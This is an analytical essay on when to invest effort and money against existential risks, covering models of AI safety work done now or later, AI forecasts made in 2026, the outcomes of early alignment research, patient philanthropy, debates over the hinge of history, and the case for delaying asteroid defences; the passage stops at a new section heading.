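The estimates themselves are a bigger worry because they vary so much. Using the lowest figure for every ratio gives 0.12 in the first model, and using the highest gives 153. In the second model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt found enough variation that swapping one colleague's figures for another's might reverse the conclusion. Based on the models, he only weakly recommended that people give more attention to AI arriving soon. He was more confident that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better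 than the other.

The probability of early AI is the easiest input to test. If the other medians are right, the first model favours the soon problem when it has more than about 6% of the total probability, and the second favours it above 25%. The researchers' median of 0.22 corresponds to 18%, so the first model favours the soon problem and the second does not.

Using Müller and Bostrom's survey would have led to the same answer in both models. A straight line between its 10% date of 2022 and its 50% date of 2040 puts the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at about 39%, and leaves a little over half for the fifty years after that. This makes the ratio p(S)/p(L) about 0.75, for which the first model gives about 11 and the second about 2.3. Interpolating between medians is crude, but the survey that Ord cited in favour of waiting makes a better case for early AI work than Cotton-Barratt's own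 colleagues did.

### Work now or the same work later

Both models compare two kinds of work done today, whereas Ord compared work today with the same work later, so neither quite fits his comparison. The first model can be adapted. Research held back until later AI is close has a relevance of 1, so research now for soon AI is worth 3.3 × n(L) times as much. If Ord's tenth is the right figure for n(L), the ratio is 0.33.

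Ord and Cotton-Barratt could therefore both have been right. A donor in 2015 who had to fund research that year should have chosen research for AI arriving soon, while a donor who could wait should have kept her money. For the donor who could wait, funding research immediately was better only if n(L) was above about 0.3. Ord's figure of 0.1 is probably too low for this purpose because it includes the chance that others would do the work anyway, which *r* already allows for. With the survey's probabilities, even 0.1 gives 1.1, which slightly favours starting. A young researcher had less choice because she couldn't save her working years for later.

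Cotton-Barratt also gave a psychological reason to expect too little work on AI that arrives soon. Someone may be right to give early AI a 1% chance, but in most of the cases where it doesn't arrive, the chance will look in hindsight like zero. It is hard to ask a person to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look like a waste of time. On the other hand, people find near and concrete dangers easier to care about, and he only tentatively thought that the fear of looking silly was stronger.

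### The forecasts in 2026

Forecasters still disagree widely about the date, partly because they have different events in mind. The research project AI Impacts has polled authors at leading AI venues since 2016. Its report *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) says respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061 in the first round, and by 2059 in the 2022 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the date as 2047 in the survey a year later. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the newest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024.

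The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting world events. Metaculus is a website where members of the public enter forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), is at the early end of the range. Its milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by the best human researchers in the world without AI.

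| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 2013 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outdoes top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
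| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the pace of science | 2038 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human researchers | 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

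The AI Impacts date is only two years later than the one Ord used, and it is for a more demanding event. The time left has shrunk from 26 years to 16, so these researchers did not simply keep predicting human-level AI 25 years ahead. But the answers depend heavily on the question. The same survey's 50% date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, adds that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field, which would bias the results the other way.

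Recent AI progress is evidence against the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that nearly all of them, including his own, had predicted too little. Superforecasters did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated progress. But these were short-range forecasts, and someone who is wrong about next year's test scores may still be right about 2050.

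Forecasts can also change within months. In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for a "weakly general" AI system was June 2028; it later moved to September 2027. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, the technical problems of 2014 had a deadline about thirteen years away, roughly half the time Ord assumed, whereas the panel's forecasts imply that he assumed too little time. Ord's own median is now 2038, close to his earlier one, but he also gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. Linear interpolation between those figures puts the chance by 2035 at over a third. If Cotton-Barratt's other estimates hold, that is high enough for the soon problem to come out ahead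 in both of his models.

### What became of the early research

Researchers in 2014 were nearsighted about the technology. Ord observes that large language models and transformers, the type of neural network behind them, did not exist then. Anyone doing technical work had to work on the systems of the time or on theory general enough to cover systems nobody had thought of.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley chose to work on theory. Its 2014 research agenda covered how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. This led to some respected mathematics, notably a 2016 paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. But companies went on to build AI by training very large neural networks, and engineers have found little in this theory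 that helps them make these networks safe.

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that a separate line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In early 2024 it gave priority to policy and public communication, because its leaders thought the alignment problem was so hard that research was very unlikely to solve it in time. That conclusion is, if anything, a reason to have started sooner, so this is not quite the waste that Ord had in mind.

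Learning from human preferences was more successful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people watch pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to behave in ways that this network scores highly. The researchers taught a simulated robot to backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, and most other chatbot developers have used some version of it.

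It is less clear how much the early start achieved. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots had good reason to make them do what customers asked, so somebody would probably have developed the method within a few years anyway. Christiano accepted in 2023 that this was becoming increasingly likely, though he still thought the work had done good overall. Some critics think the work did harm by making chatbots profitable, which drew more money into the race to build stronger AI. If they are right, this early research left less time for other safety research.

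The two cases fit Ord's account of nearsightedness fairly well. The method that people still use came from experiments on existing systems, while the theory for systems that didn't exist has found few uses so far. The cases also fit his exception, since Christiano had worked on logic with MIRI's researchers in 2013, and some of that theory's value may have come through the people it attracted.

Two well-known projects are not enough to judge the whole policy. Nobody knows what the same people would have done if they had spent those years recruiting, or what the theory would be worth now if AI had developed differently. Even the final result would not settle whether Ord's advice was good in 2014. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports Ord's remark that feeling like a "chump" about a project that events have overtaken isn't the same as having made the wrong decision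 in expectation. That applies to MIRI's theorists as much as to anyone who waited. In hindsight, it is easier to check parts of the argument, such as whether people in 2014 could foresee which systems would matter, than to check a probability.

### Whether growth was the better investment

The field did grow. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, was a remarkable sum for AI safety in January 2015. Ten years later, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million through a single call for technical proposals. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted roughly 1,100 people working full-time in the field, a little over half of them in technical research. Total spending is harder to estimate because AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety.

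AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, is an even younger field. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field Dafoe was trying to found now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

Deliberate recruiting may explain only part of this growth. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that attention to a problem comes mainly from earlier attention to it. But AI also drew attention by becoming impressive, especially after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and many people would have started to worry without any contact with the small institutes of 2014. The more growth came from outside, the better the first model fits, and the less an early hour of recruiting was worth.

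In January 2026 Toby Tremlett brought Ord's essay back to the front of the EA Forum and polled users on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth since 2014, at the expense of research. The user Mjreard thought so, although he called the decade "a pretty marked success". He wrote that the movement still had too little talent and power for the largest problems and had several times drawn energy away from projects that were growing well. Ulf Graf agreed more cautiously and pointed to the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to think about meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones.

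A handful of replies can't settle the question. Community growth reached most of the people who answer on such a forum, and the replies leave out those who left the movement or never heard of it because it spent too little on recruiting. The replies are also about the whole effective altruism movement, and AI safety might have needed a different balance.

### Planning without a date

Ord's essay recommended about a decade of growth before the emphasis moved to research, and that decade is over. In "Broad Timelines", published in March 2026, he wants people to plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing a short or a long forecast, and he does not simply announce that the time for research has come. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

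He thinks that governments and academics do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. For years he thought there was no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to go from plan to influence, and he estimates a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

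He went further when speaking to Wiblin in July 2026, saying that even a project that loses half its expected value in this way can be worth choosing if it would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternatives. He would like people to specialise. He thinks those who can achieve something now should do it, those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it, and the community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date.

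A commenter on Ord's essay accepts its wide range of dates but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Given a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, the commenter thinks most people should concentrate on early AI, because less will have changed by then, so plans can be more specific, and because early AI is both more neglected and more dangerous. Work for an early date also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work for a late date does if AI comes early.

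The record since 2014 gives this last claim some support. Preference learning was developed for the systems of 2017 and is still used, while MIRI's theory, which was meant to apply to almost any future AI, has been of little use for the AI that was later built. Dafoe's new field is a counterexample. It took years to become useful, and would have been a poor choice for someone who was sure in 2016 that AI would transform the world by 2020.

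## Investing money now to spend on risk later

Unlike a researcher's working years, a donor's money can be saved for later. She can put it in shares today and leave instructions to spend it on existential risk in 2126. This is called patient philanthropy. Benjamin Franklin tried it in 1790, with more modest aims, by leaving £1,000 (then about $4,400) to each of Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5% interest for a hundred years, spend about three-quarters of the proceeds on public works, and lend out the rest for another hundred years. Franklin expected each fund to hold £131,000 after the first century and just over £4 million after the second, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

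After two hundred years, Boston had nearly $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. Some borrowers hadn't repaid, and fewer young men wanted the loans once factories had replaced workshops. Boston put most of its money with an insurance company, while Philadelphia kept lending. Prices had risen roughly fifteenfold, so Boston's fund had grown about 75 times in real terms, or perhaps 300 times if the city had spent nothing at the halfway point. By comparison, MacAskill (2020) calculates in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that money invested at a real return of 5% grows 17,000 times in two centuries.

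But neither city lost the money, and Boston's first payout helped found a technical college that still exists. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which the charity Founders Pledge launched in 2021, uses the same method for future generations. It reportedly started with about $1 million. Its managers may hold the money for decades or centuries, until they find an exceptional opportunity.

### What a dollar is worth after a century

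At a real return of 5%, a dollar grows to about $131 in a hundred years (1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131), which is how Franklin arrived at his £131,000. But if there is a 1% chance each year that the fund is lost or misused, through fraud, confiscation, war or trustees who spend it on something else, it has only a 37% chance of lasting the century, and the expected value of that dollar falls to about $48.

The opportunity may also disappear because the catastrophe happens, the danger passes, or somebody else deals with it. If the chance of that is 2% a year, the opportunity has only a 13% chance of lasting the century. The expected multiple is then about 6, so waiting is better only if a dollar spent in 2126 does at least a sixth as much good as a dollar spent today.

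The table shows the expected multiple for other assumptions, keeping the 1% yearly chance of loss or misuse.

| Yearly chance that the opportunity ends | 3% return | 5% return | 7% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 48 | 318 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 18 | 116 |
| 2% | 0.9 | 6.4 | 42 |
| 4% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

Small changes in the yearly rates make a large difference over a century, and nobody knows these rates to within a percentage point. For AI, the yearly chance of the opportunity ending could be near the bottom of the table or higher. Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years is about 4.4% a year. If its arrival ends the opportunity, a dollar invested at 5% for those five years has an expected value of 97 cents.

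The expected multiple of 6 also depends on an unlikely outcome. The fund and the opportunity both survive in only about 5% of cases, and the donor then has 131 times her money. That is a good bet if the last dollar does as much good as the first, which is roughly true of a small fund in a large field. But a fund that dominates its field will have diminishing returns. If the good it does grows with the square root of its size, 131 times the money does about 11 times the good, and a 5% chance of that is worth only about half of what the donor could have achieved by spending the money now.

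The law can also limit how much a funder saves. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would cancel a 5% return.

### How other people's impatience helps

Investment returns are high partly because people would rather have things now. Suppose investors will part with a dollar only if they get 7% more next year. Two percentage points compensate for their impatience, and the other five for how much more it will cost next year to make somebody equally better off. A donor who cares as much about next year's people as this year's earns the full 7% but needs only 5% more money to do the same good, so each year of waiting lets her do about 2% more good.

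A forum post, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, makes a similar argument about aid to the poor. It assumes that the benefit of consumption grows logarithmically, so a small gift does good in proportion to its size divided by the recipients' existing consumption. If their consumption grows by 2% a year and invested money by 5%, investing a sum for a century and then giving it away does about 18 times as much good as giving it now. The calculation leaves out any lasting benefit of the early gift, such as a business the recipient starts with it or the later life of a child it saves.

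Existential risk is harder to fit into either calculation because no one can reliably forecast the price of reducing it. Better tools could lower that price, while many wealthy funders could raise it by using up the best opportunities.

The economist Philip Trammell has worked out what a patient donor should do when other donors are less patient. The model in Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, has funders who care about the same good but discount its future benefits at different rates. Each has a fixed budget, and returns diminish with the total that all of them spend at a given time. A funder on her own should spend this share of her fund each year:

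share = r − (r − δ) ÷ η

Here r is the rate of return on investments, δ is the rate at which the funder discounts future benefits, and η measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish. With logarithmic returns, η is 1 and the share is δ, so a funder who discounts at 5% a year should spend 5% of her fund each year. Even a funder with no impatience needs a positive δ, because each year carries some risk of extinction or of another event that makes later spending useless.

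The formula is sensitive to η. With a 5% return and a 1% discount rate, the patient funder spends 3% a year if η is 2 but never spends anything if η is 0.8. MacAskill doubts that waiting could be best forever, because people will learn more slowly as the important discoveries run out, and every generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

Now put two funders together. Suppose the impatient one discounts at 5% and has $90 million, the patient one discounts at 1% and has $10 million, returns are logarithmic, and both commit to a schedule at the start. The impatient funder pays for everything at first, and the patient one saves every cent until a date T that satisfies

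e^(0.05T) = 1 + (5% ÷ 1%) × (90 ÷ 10) = 46

This makes T about 77 years. By then the impatient funder has nothing left, while the patient fund has grown more than fortyfold and can take over. If the patient funder started with half of the money, she would wait only 36 years, but with 1% she would wait 124. She waits because, by her standards, the impatient funder is already spending too much in the early years, so an extra dollar then would do less good than one spent after the impatient funder has run out.

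Trammell finds that a patient funder's proportional gain from patience grows without limit as her share of the money approaches zero. Once she is rich enough, she can also subsidise other funders to spend on the schedule she prefers. Trammell concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

However, the other funders may exploit her patience. If they know she will fund work in the later decades, they can spend their own money even faster, and some of her savings will then only offset their faster spending.

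The model has a bigger problem with protection against extinction. In the model, impatient funders spend too much on the good early, but most of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to later generations, so impatient governments and donors may spend too little on it in every decade, including this one. A patient donor can leave malaria in the 2020s to impatient funders, but she can't assume that they will also pay for research on engineered pandemics. She may be one of the few people willing to fund that research, which is a reason to spend now.

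### Is this the most influential time?

Whether to save also depends on how today's opportunities compare with later ones, which MacAskill's influentialness measures. It counts only direct spending, not investment, and depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all later history, but had no way of finding out, did not live at an influential time in this sense.

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill takes this to mean that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, and he describes two views that would support this claim.

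According to the time of perils view, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself before becoming wise enough not to. On this view, if humanity survives the next few centuries, the danger will fall to a low level and stay there. The other view is that a technology will soon allow whoever controls it to lock in their values permanently. MacAskill associates this view with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect superintelligence to bring about such a lock-in.

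MacAskill thinks both views need far better evidence than they have. His first argument is about base rates. Before looking at any evidence, a person in Scotland should put the chance that she is one of the hundred funniest people there at 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, if humanity settles a small part of the galaxy, there may be a trillion trillion people still to come, and the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

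Raising a claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence that is about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of roughly three. The arguments about AI and engineered pandemics are informal, and MacAskill doesn't see how they could be millions of times stronger evidence than a good trial.

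He adds that the conclusion is fishy. If someone deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if we conclude that we happen to live at the most important time in history, the most likely explanation is that we have reasoned badly. Present dangers are more vivid than future ones, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate the risk.

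MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual, because humanity still lives on a single planet and the economy is growing much faster than it can sustain for long. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he takes these considerations into account and puts the probability that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he calls "very made-up and very unstable".

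### The dispute over the prior

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that the tiny starting probability depends on assuming an enormous future. People who believe in a time of perils are unsure that the future will be enormous. If N is the number of people to come, the starting probability should therefore be the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N.

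For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that a million more will follow. The average number of centuries remaining is about 900,000, but the chance that this century is the most influential of them is at least 10%, because if it is the last, it is the only one remaining. In Mogensen's own example, a 10% chance that the present generation is the last makes the prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude larger than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

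MacAskill clarified in 2020 that he meant the joint claim that we live at the most influential time and that a vast future follows. His calculation is right for that claim, but Mogensen thinks the joint claim is different from the one in dispute. Anyone who knew the joint claim was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, because it implies that humanity survives.

For a donor, the difference may partly be about where to count the risk that the future ends early. Savings are useless in such a future, so the risk counts against saving either way. MacAskill includes it in the discount rate, as Trammell does, and leaves it out of influentialness. A donor who cites the tiny probability as a reason to save therefore also has to account for the discount rate.

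Ord raised a different objection in the comments on the 2019 post. He thinks the prior should fall over time, because an early extinction or lock-in rules out a later one. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has not happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without an event of this kind, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000 for the coming century. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years, since more people means more chances for something to happen. By that measure the coming century is about a twentieth of human history so far, which raises the chance to around 5%. A variant of the rule that he likes better gives 2.5%.

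MacAskill answered that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. If exactly three people will ever live, their probabilities of being the most influential should sum to one, but under the rule they sum to only three-quarters. The rule's results also depend on whether the count begins with our species, with farming or with the steam engine.

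Ord agreed about strength, and said he would use the rule only where an early event prevents later ones. He thought MacAskill's method proved too much, since it seems to show, before anyone examines the evidence on weapons or viruses, that extinction or lock-in in the next century is almost impossible. Both accept that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but they disagree about how quickly the probability should fall. It seems unwise to commit a large sum of money based on either answer. Giving even modest weight to Ord's prior removes the need for evidence ten million times stronger than chance.

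### Will later donors know better?

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that knowledge will probably continue to grow, so we should leave our money to people who will understand more than we do. An educated European in 1600, for example, believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew from piles of straw. He knew of hardly any existential risk, could have done nothing about one, and held moral views that would horrify us. If he wanted to improve the distant future, he would have done best to leave his money to us. MacAskill thinks much the same is true of a donor in 1970, before scientists had developed the idea of nuclear winter.

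He measures the value of knowledge by how much it improves the chance of choosing well. If we have a 60% chance of choosing well and a later donor has an 80% chance, her decision is worth a third more than ours. That gain is small compared with a 131-fold return. It would be much greater if we know so little now that our best efforts do harm, which MacAskill thinks is possible.

Mogensen finds the line between spending and investing too unclear to support this argument. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as an investment, but seems to count a lasting change in society's values as direct spending. If anything done for the distant future is an investment, then everything longtermists do is investment. Mogensen also denies that a rising trend in the good people can do by spending favours saving. If the good they can do by investing has always risen with it, the trend gives no reason to prefer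 either.

That last reply works only if money tends to lose value or get lost before it is spent. Otherwise, anybody could gain from the trend by holding on to the money for a century. Money does get lost, however. The man of 1600 should perhaps have preferred us to have his money, but with a 1% yearly chance of loss, a fund he set up then would have had less than a 2% chance of reaching the year 2000.

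### How long the perils last

If the time of perils view is right, money saved for later has to reach the people working on the risks before the perilous period ends. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, calculates how much the length of that period matters. In its model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, and the risk of extinction is 20% per century during the perilous period. The model assumes that a donor can cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

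If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, a donor's safety work is worth 16 centuries of human existence. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the work is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably not survive that long anyway. If the period is short but the later risk is 1% per century, the work is worth only 1.6 centuries. On this view, safety work therefore has enormous value only if the danger ends soon and almost completely. In that case, the donor has at most a century or two to spend her savings.

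The paper gives reasons to doubt that the danger will end in this way. If new technology makes the present dangerous, later technology could be even more dangerous. Sagan and Ord hope for greater wisdom but don't explain how it would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more and more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But consumption causes the risk in that model, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. The paper sets aside the possibility that many longtermists take most seriously, which is that AI itself will end the danger.

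If extinction risk persists, later donors would still have plenty to work on, which removes one objection to saving money now. But persistent risk also makes preventing extinction less valuable, for later donors as well as present ones, because humanity may survive one threat only to die out a few centuries later.

### Why the ranking doesn't settle it

Even if MacAskill is right that this is not the most influential time ever, investing helps a donor only if her money lasts until a better one. If the best century begins in the year 12,000, a fund with a 1% yearly chance of loss has about two chances in 10⁴⁴ of lasting that long. Compound interest can't make up for this, because no fund can outgrow the world economy indefinitely. MacAskill points out that growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

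He accepts that we should compare the present with times that savings could reach, perhaps the next thousand years. He thinks the argument for saving still holds, because life on a single planet and rapid growth would make the next few centuries about as influential as this one. That may be so, but this doesn't address the view that a lock-in will happen within decades, which is a reason for thinking the present special that doesn't apply to the 2120s.

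Even if now is the most influential time, waiting could still do more good. That depends on how fast influentialness changes compared with how fast money grows after allowing for losses. If a dollar does ten times as much good today as it will in a century, waiting is better if the money is expected to grow 48-fold after losses, but worse if it is expected to grow only 6-fold. In the 2019 post, however, MacAskill finds it plausible that people should put significant resources into present risks even if the chance that this is the most influential time is only 0.1%.

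### A spending plan for AI safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how quickly funders should spend the money they have set aside for AI risk. Their model has a single funder who controls all of it. Each year she spends some on research, some on influence over the companies that build AI, and invests the rest. With their default settings, the stock of research R changes each year by

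(spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03 × R

In the model, doubling spending on research produces only about 23% more new research, and 3% of existing research becomes obsolete each year. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years, and becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. Accumulated research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model is used to find the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success, weighting each year by the probability that AGI arrives then.

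Cook and Corlouer assumed that $4 billion was available and that its growth would slow from 20% a year to 8.5%. They discounted success by 2% a year to account for the risk of other catastrophes. The table gives the approximate share of the fund spent each year up to 2030 in the model.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
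| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Actual spending was between 1% and 3%. Compared with spending a steady 4%, the best schedule raised the chance of success by about 39% in relative terms for a problem of medium difficulty with AGI expected in 2030, but by less than 2% for a hard problem with AGI expected in 2050.

The "hard" row contains both the fastest spending and the slowest, so the funder can't decide how fast to spend from difficulty alone. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, she must spend heavily to make much progress along the S-curve. If AGI is further off, she does better to save until she can afford to reach the steep part.

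Cook chose the model's inputs, of which there are about forty, and says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The method also doesn't always find the best schedule. Cook and Corlouer consider the model's treatment of other people's research its biggest weakness. The model doesn't properly account for work that the funder doesn't pay for. This weakness matters most when AGI is decades away, which is also when the deferral argument relies most on such work.

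On the EA Forum, a reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2% discount rate was much too high. A lower rate would favour slower spending. The reader was also puzzled that the heaviest spending came after the most likely year for AGI, and wondered whether this discredited the model. But it can make sense to hold some money back in case AGI comes late, while the fund is growing faster than the yearly probability of AGI is falling.

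The model's $32.3 billion estimate of the effective altruism movement's wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Within three weeks of the paper's publication, FTX had collapsed and his fortune was gone. Without it, the movement's money had grown by only 6% or 7% a year since 2015, compared with the 20% used in the model.

FTX's bankruptcy can be used to argue either for spending early or for waiting. Money that the effective altruism movement had already spent on training researchers by 2021 could not be lost in the bankruptcy, although FTX's administrators tried to recover some of the company's grants. A patient donor would answer that Bankman-Fried's fortune was never a proper fund, and that most of it would still exist if he had moved it into ordinary shares under independent trustees.

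The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* leads to the same general conclusion about timing. In it, a group of donors chooses a spending rate once a decade for two centuries. In an earlier version, money left over after AGI had no value, and the recommended choice was sometimes to spend everything. The later version counts the value of that money, and the recommended spending is slower. In both versions, donors should spend faster the sooner they expect AGI.

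If human-level AI arrives on the early dates that MacAskill now takes seriously, a fund that pays out in 2126 would come long after the events it was meant to influence. Saving for only a few years avoids this problem. When Cook and Corlouer gave the funder in their model six months' warning of AGI, during which she could spend a tenth of her money, her chance of success rose by 36%. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also made it best for her to spend faster beforehand.

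## Searching for asteroids now and building defences later

Astronomers have already found most large asteroids and calculated their orbits, so they could give about a century's warning if one of these were going to hit Earth. A funder who worries about AI would be glad of six months. People can therefore search for asteroids now and leave building defences until they are needed. Surveys have searched the sky for decades, but no government keeps a system ready to deflect a large asteroid, and two scientists argued in 1994 that no government should keep one.

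### How often large objects hit

*Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) puts the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide. Such an impact would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Sagan and Ostro expected one about every 500,000 years, which makes the chance in any century about 1 in 5,000. An object 200 metres wide, which might affect the world's climate, hits Earth about every 10,000 years.

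If each catastrophe kills 1.5 billion people, asteroids kill an average of 3,000 people a year, whereas smoking was killing about 3 million. Sagan and Ostro accepted that the end of civilisation is a different kind of loss from deaths spread over many years. But anyone who makes this distinction should compare asteroids with other unlikely disasters that could end civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic, and nobody had shown that asteroids were the most dangerous of these.

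In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit, out of an estimated 2,000. A proposed survey called Spaceguard was meant to find more than 95% of them within 30 years, for $300 million. Later surveys came close to that target. In *The Precipice*, Ord says that astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide, and puts the total at only about 920.

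None of the known asteroids of this size is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years, so nearly all the remaining danger comes from the undiscovered 5%. Ord puts the chance of an impact at 1 in 6,000 for an average century but 1 in 120,000 for the next one, a twentyfold reduction that came from searching, without deflecting any asteroids.

The catalogue is much less complete for smaller objects. About 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are more than 140 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* reports that astronomers have found fewer than half of them. The warning for an undiscovered asteroid could be a few years or none.

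### The argument against a standing defence

In 1994, the most discussed way to deflect an asteroid was to explode nuclear weapons of up to 20 megatons each near it. One large push might break the asteroid apart, so Sagan and Ostro thought the only prudent way was to "herd" it with several smaller explosions and measure its orbit after each.

Anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer a harmless one into it. That is harder, but in their view not by orders of magnitude. They and their colleagues calculated that about 60 megatons would be enough to make the asteroid 1991 OA hit the Earth in 2070. They didn't think the prospect of mass death would deter everyone, and pointed out that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945.

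The search also makes misuse easier. Of the 100 large asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough for somebody to redirect it into the Earth. If all 2,000 were catalogued, there would be one about every five years. Sagan and Ostro still favoured the search, because a list of orbits is harmless without the means to change them. They wanted to postpone developing those means until somebody found a threatening asteroid. The warning would probably come many decades ahead, so humanity would "lose almost nothing" by waiting, and later technology would probably be cheaper and safer.

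They gave no figure for the risk of misuse, but the natural risk shows how low it would have to be. Suppose that a standing system would stop every natural impact, and that a deliberate impact would kill as many people as a natural one. The system then does more harm than good if the yearly chance of misuse is above the figure in the last column. (The table leaves out comets.)

| State of the search | Natural risk per century | Break-even chance of misuse per year |
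|---|---|---|
| No large asteroids found | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 95% found, none of them a threat | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| The same, and 90% of the remaining threats would be found in time to build a defence | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because a standing system adds no protection against an impact that a system built later would also prevent. Better searching therefore weakens the case for a standing system. It would also be hard to show that the risk of misuse is so low, since even a thousand years without an incident would not rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000.

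### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

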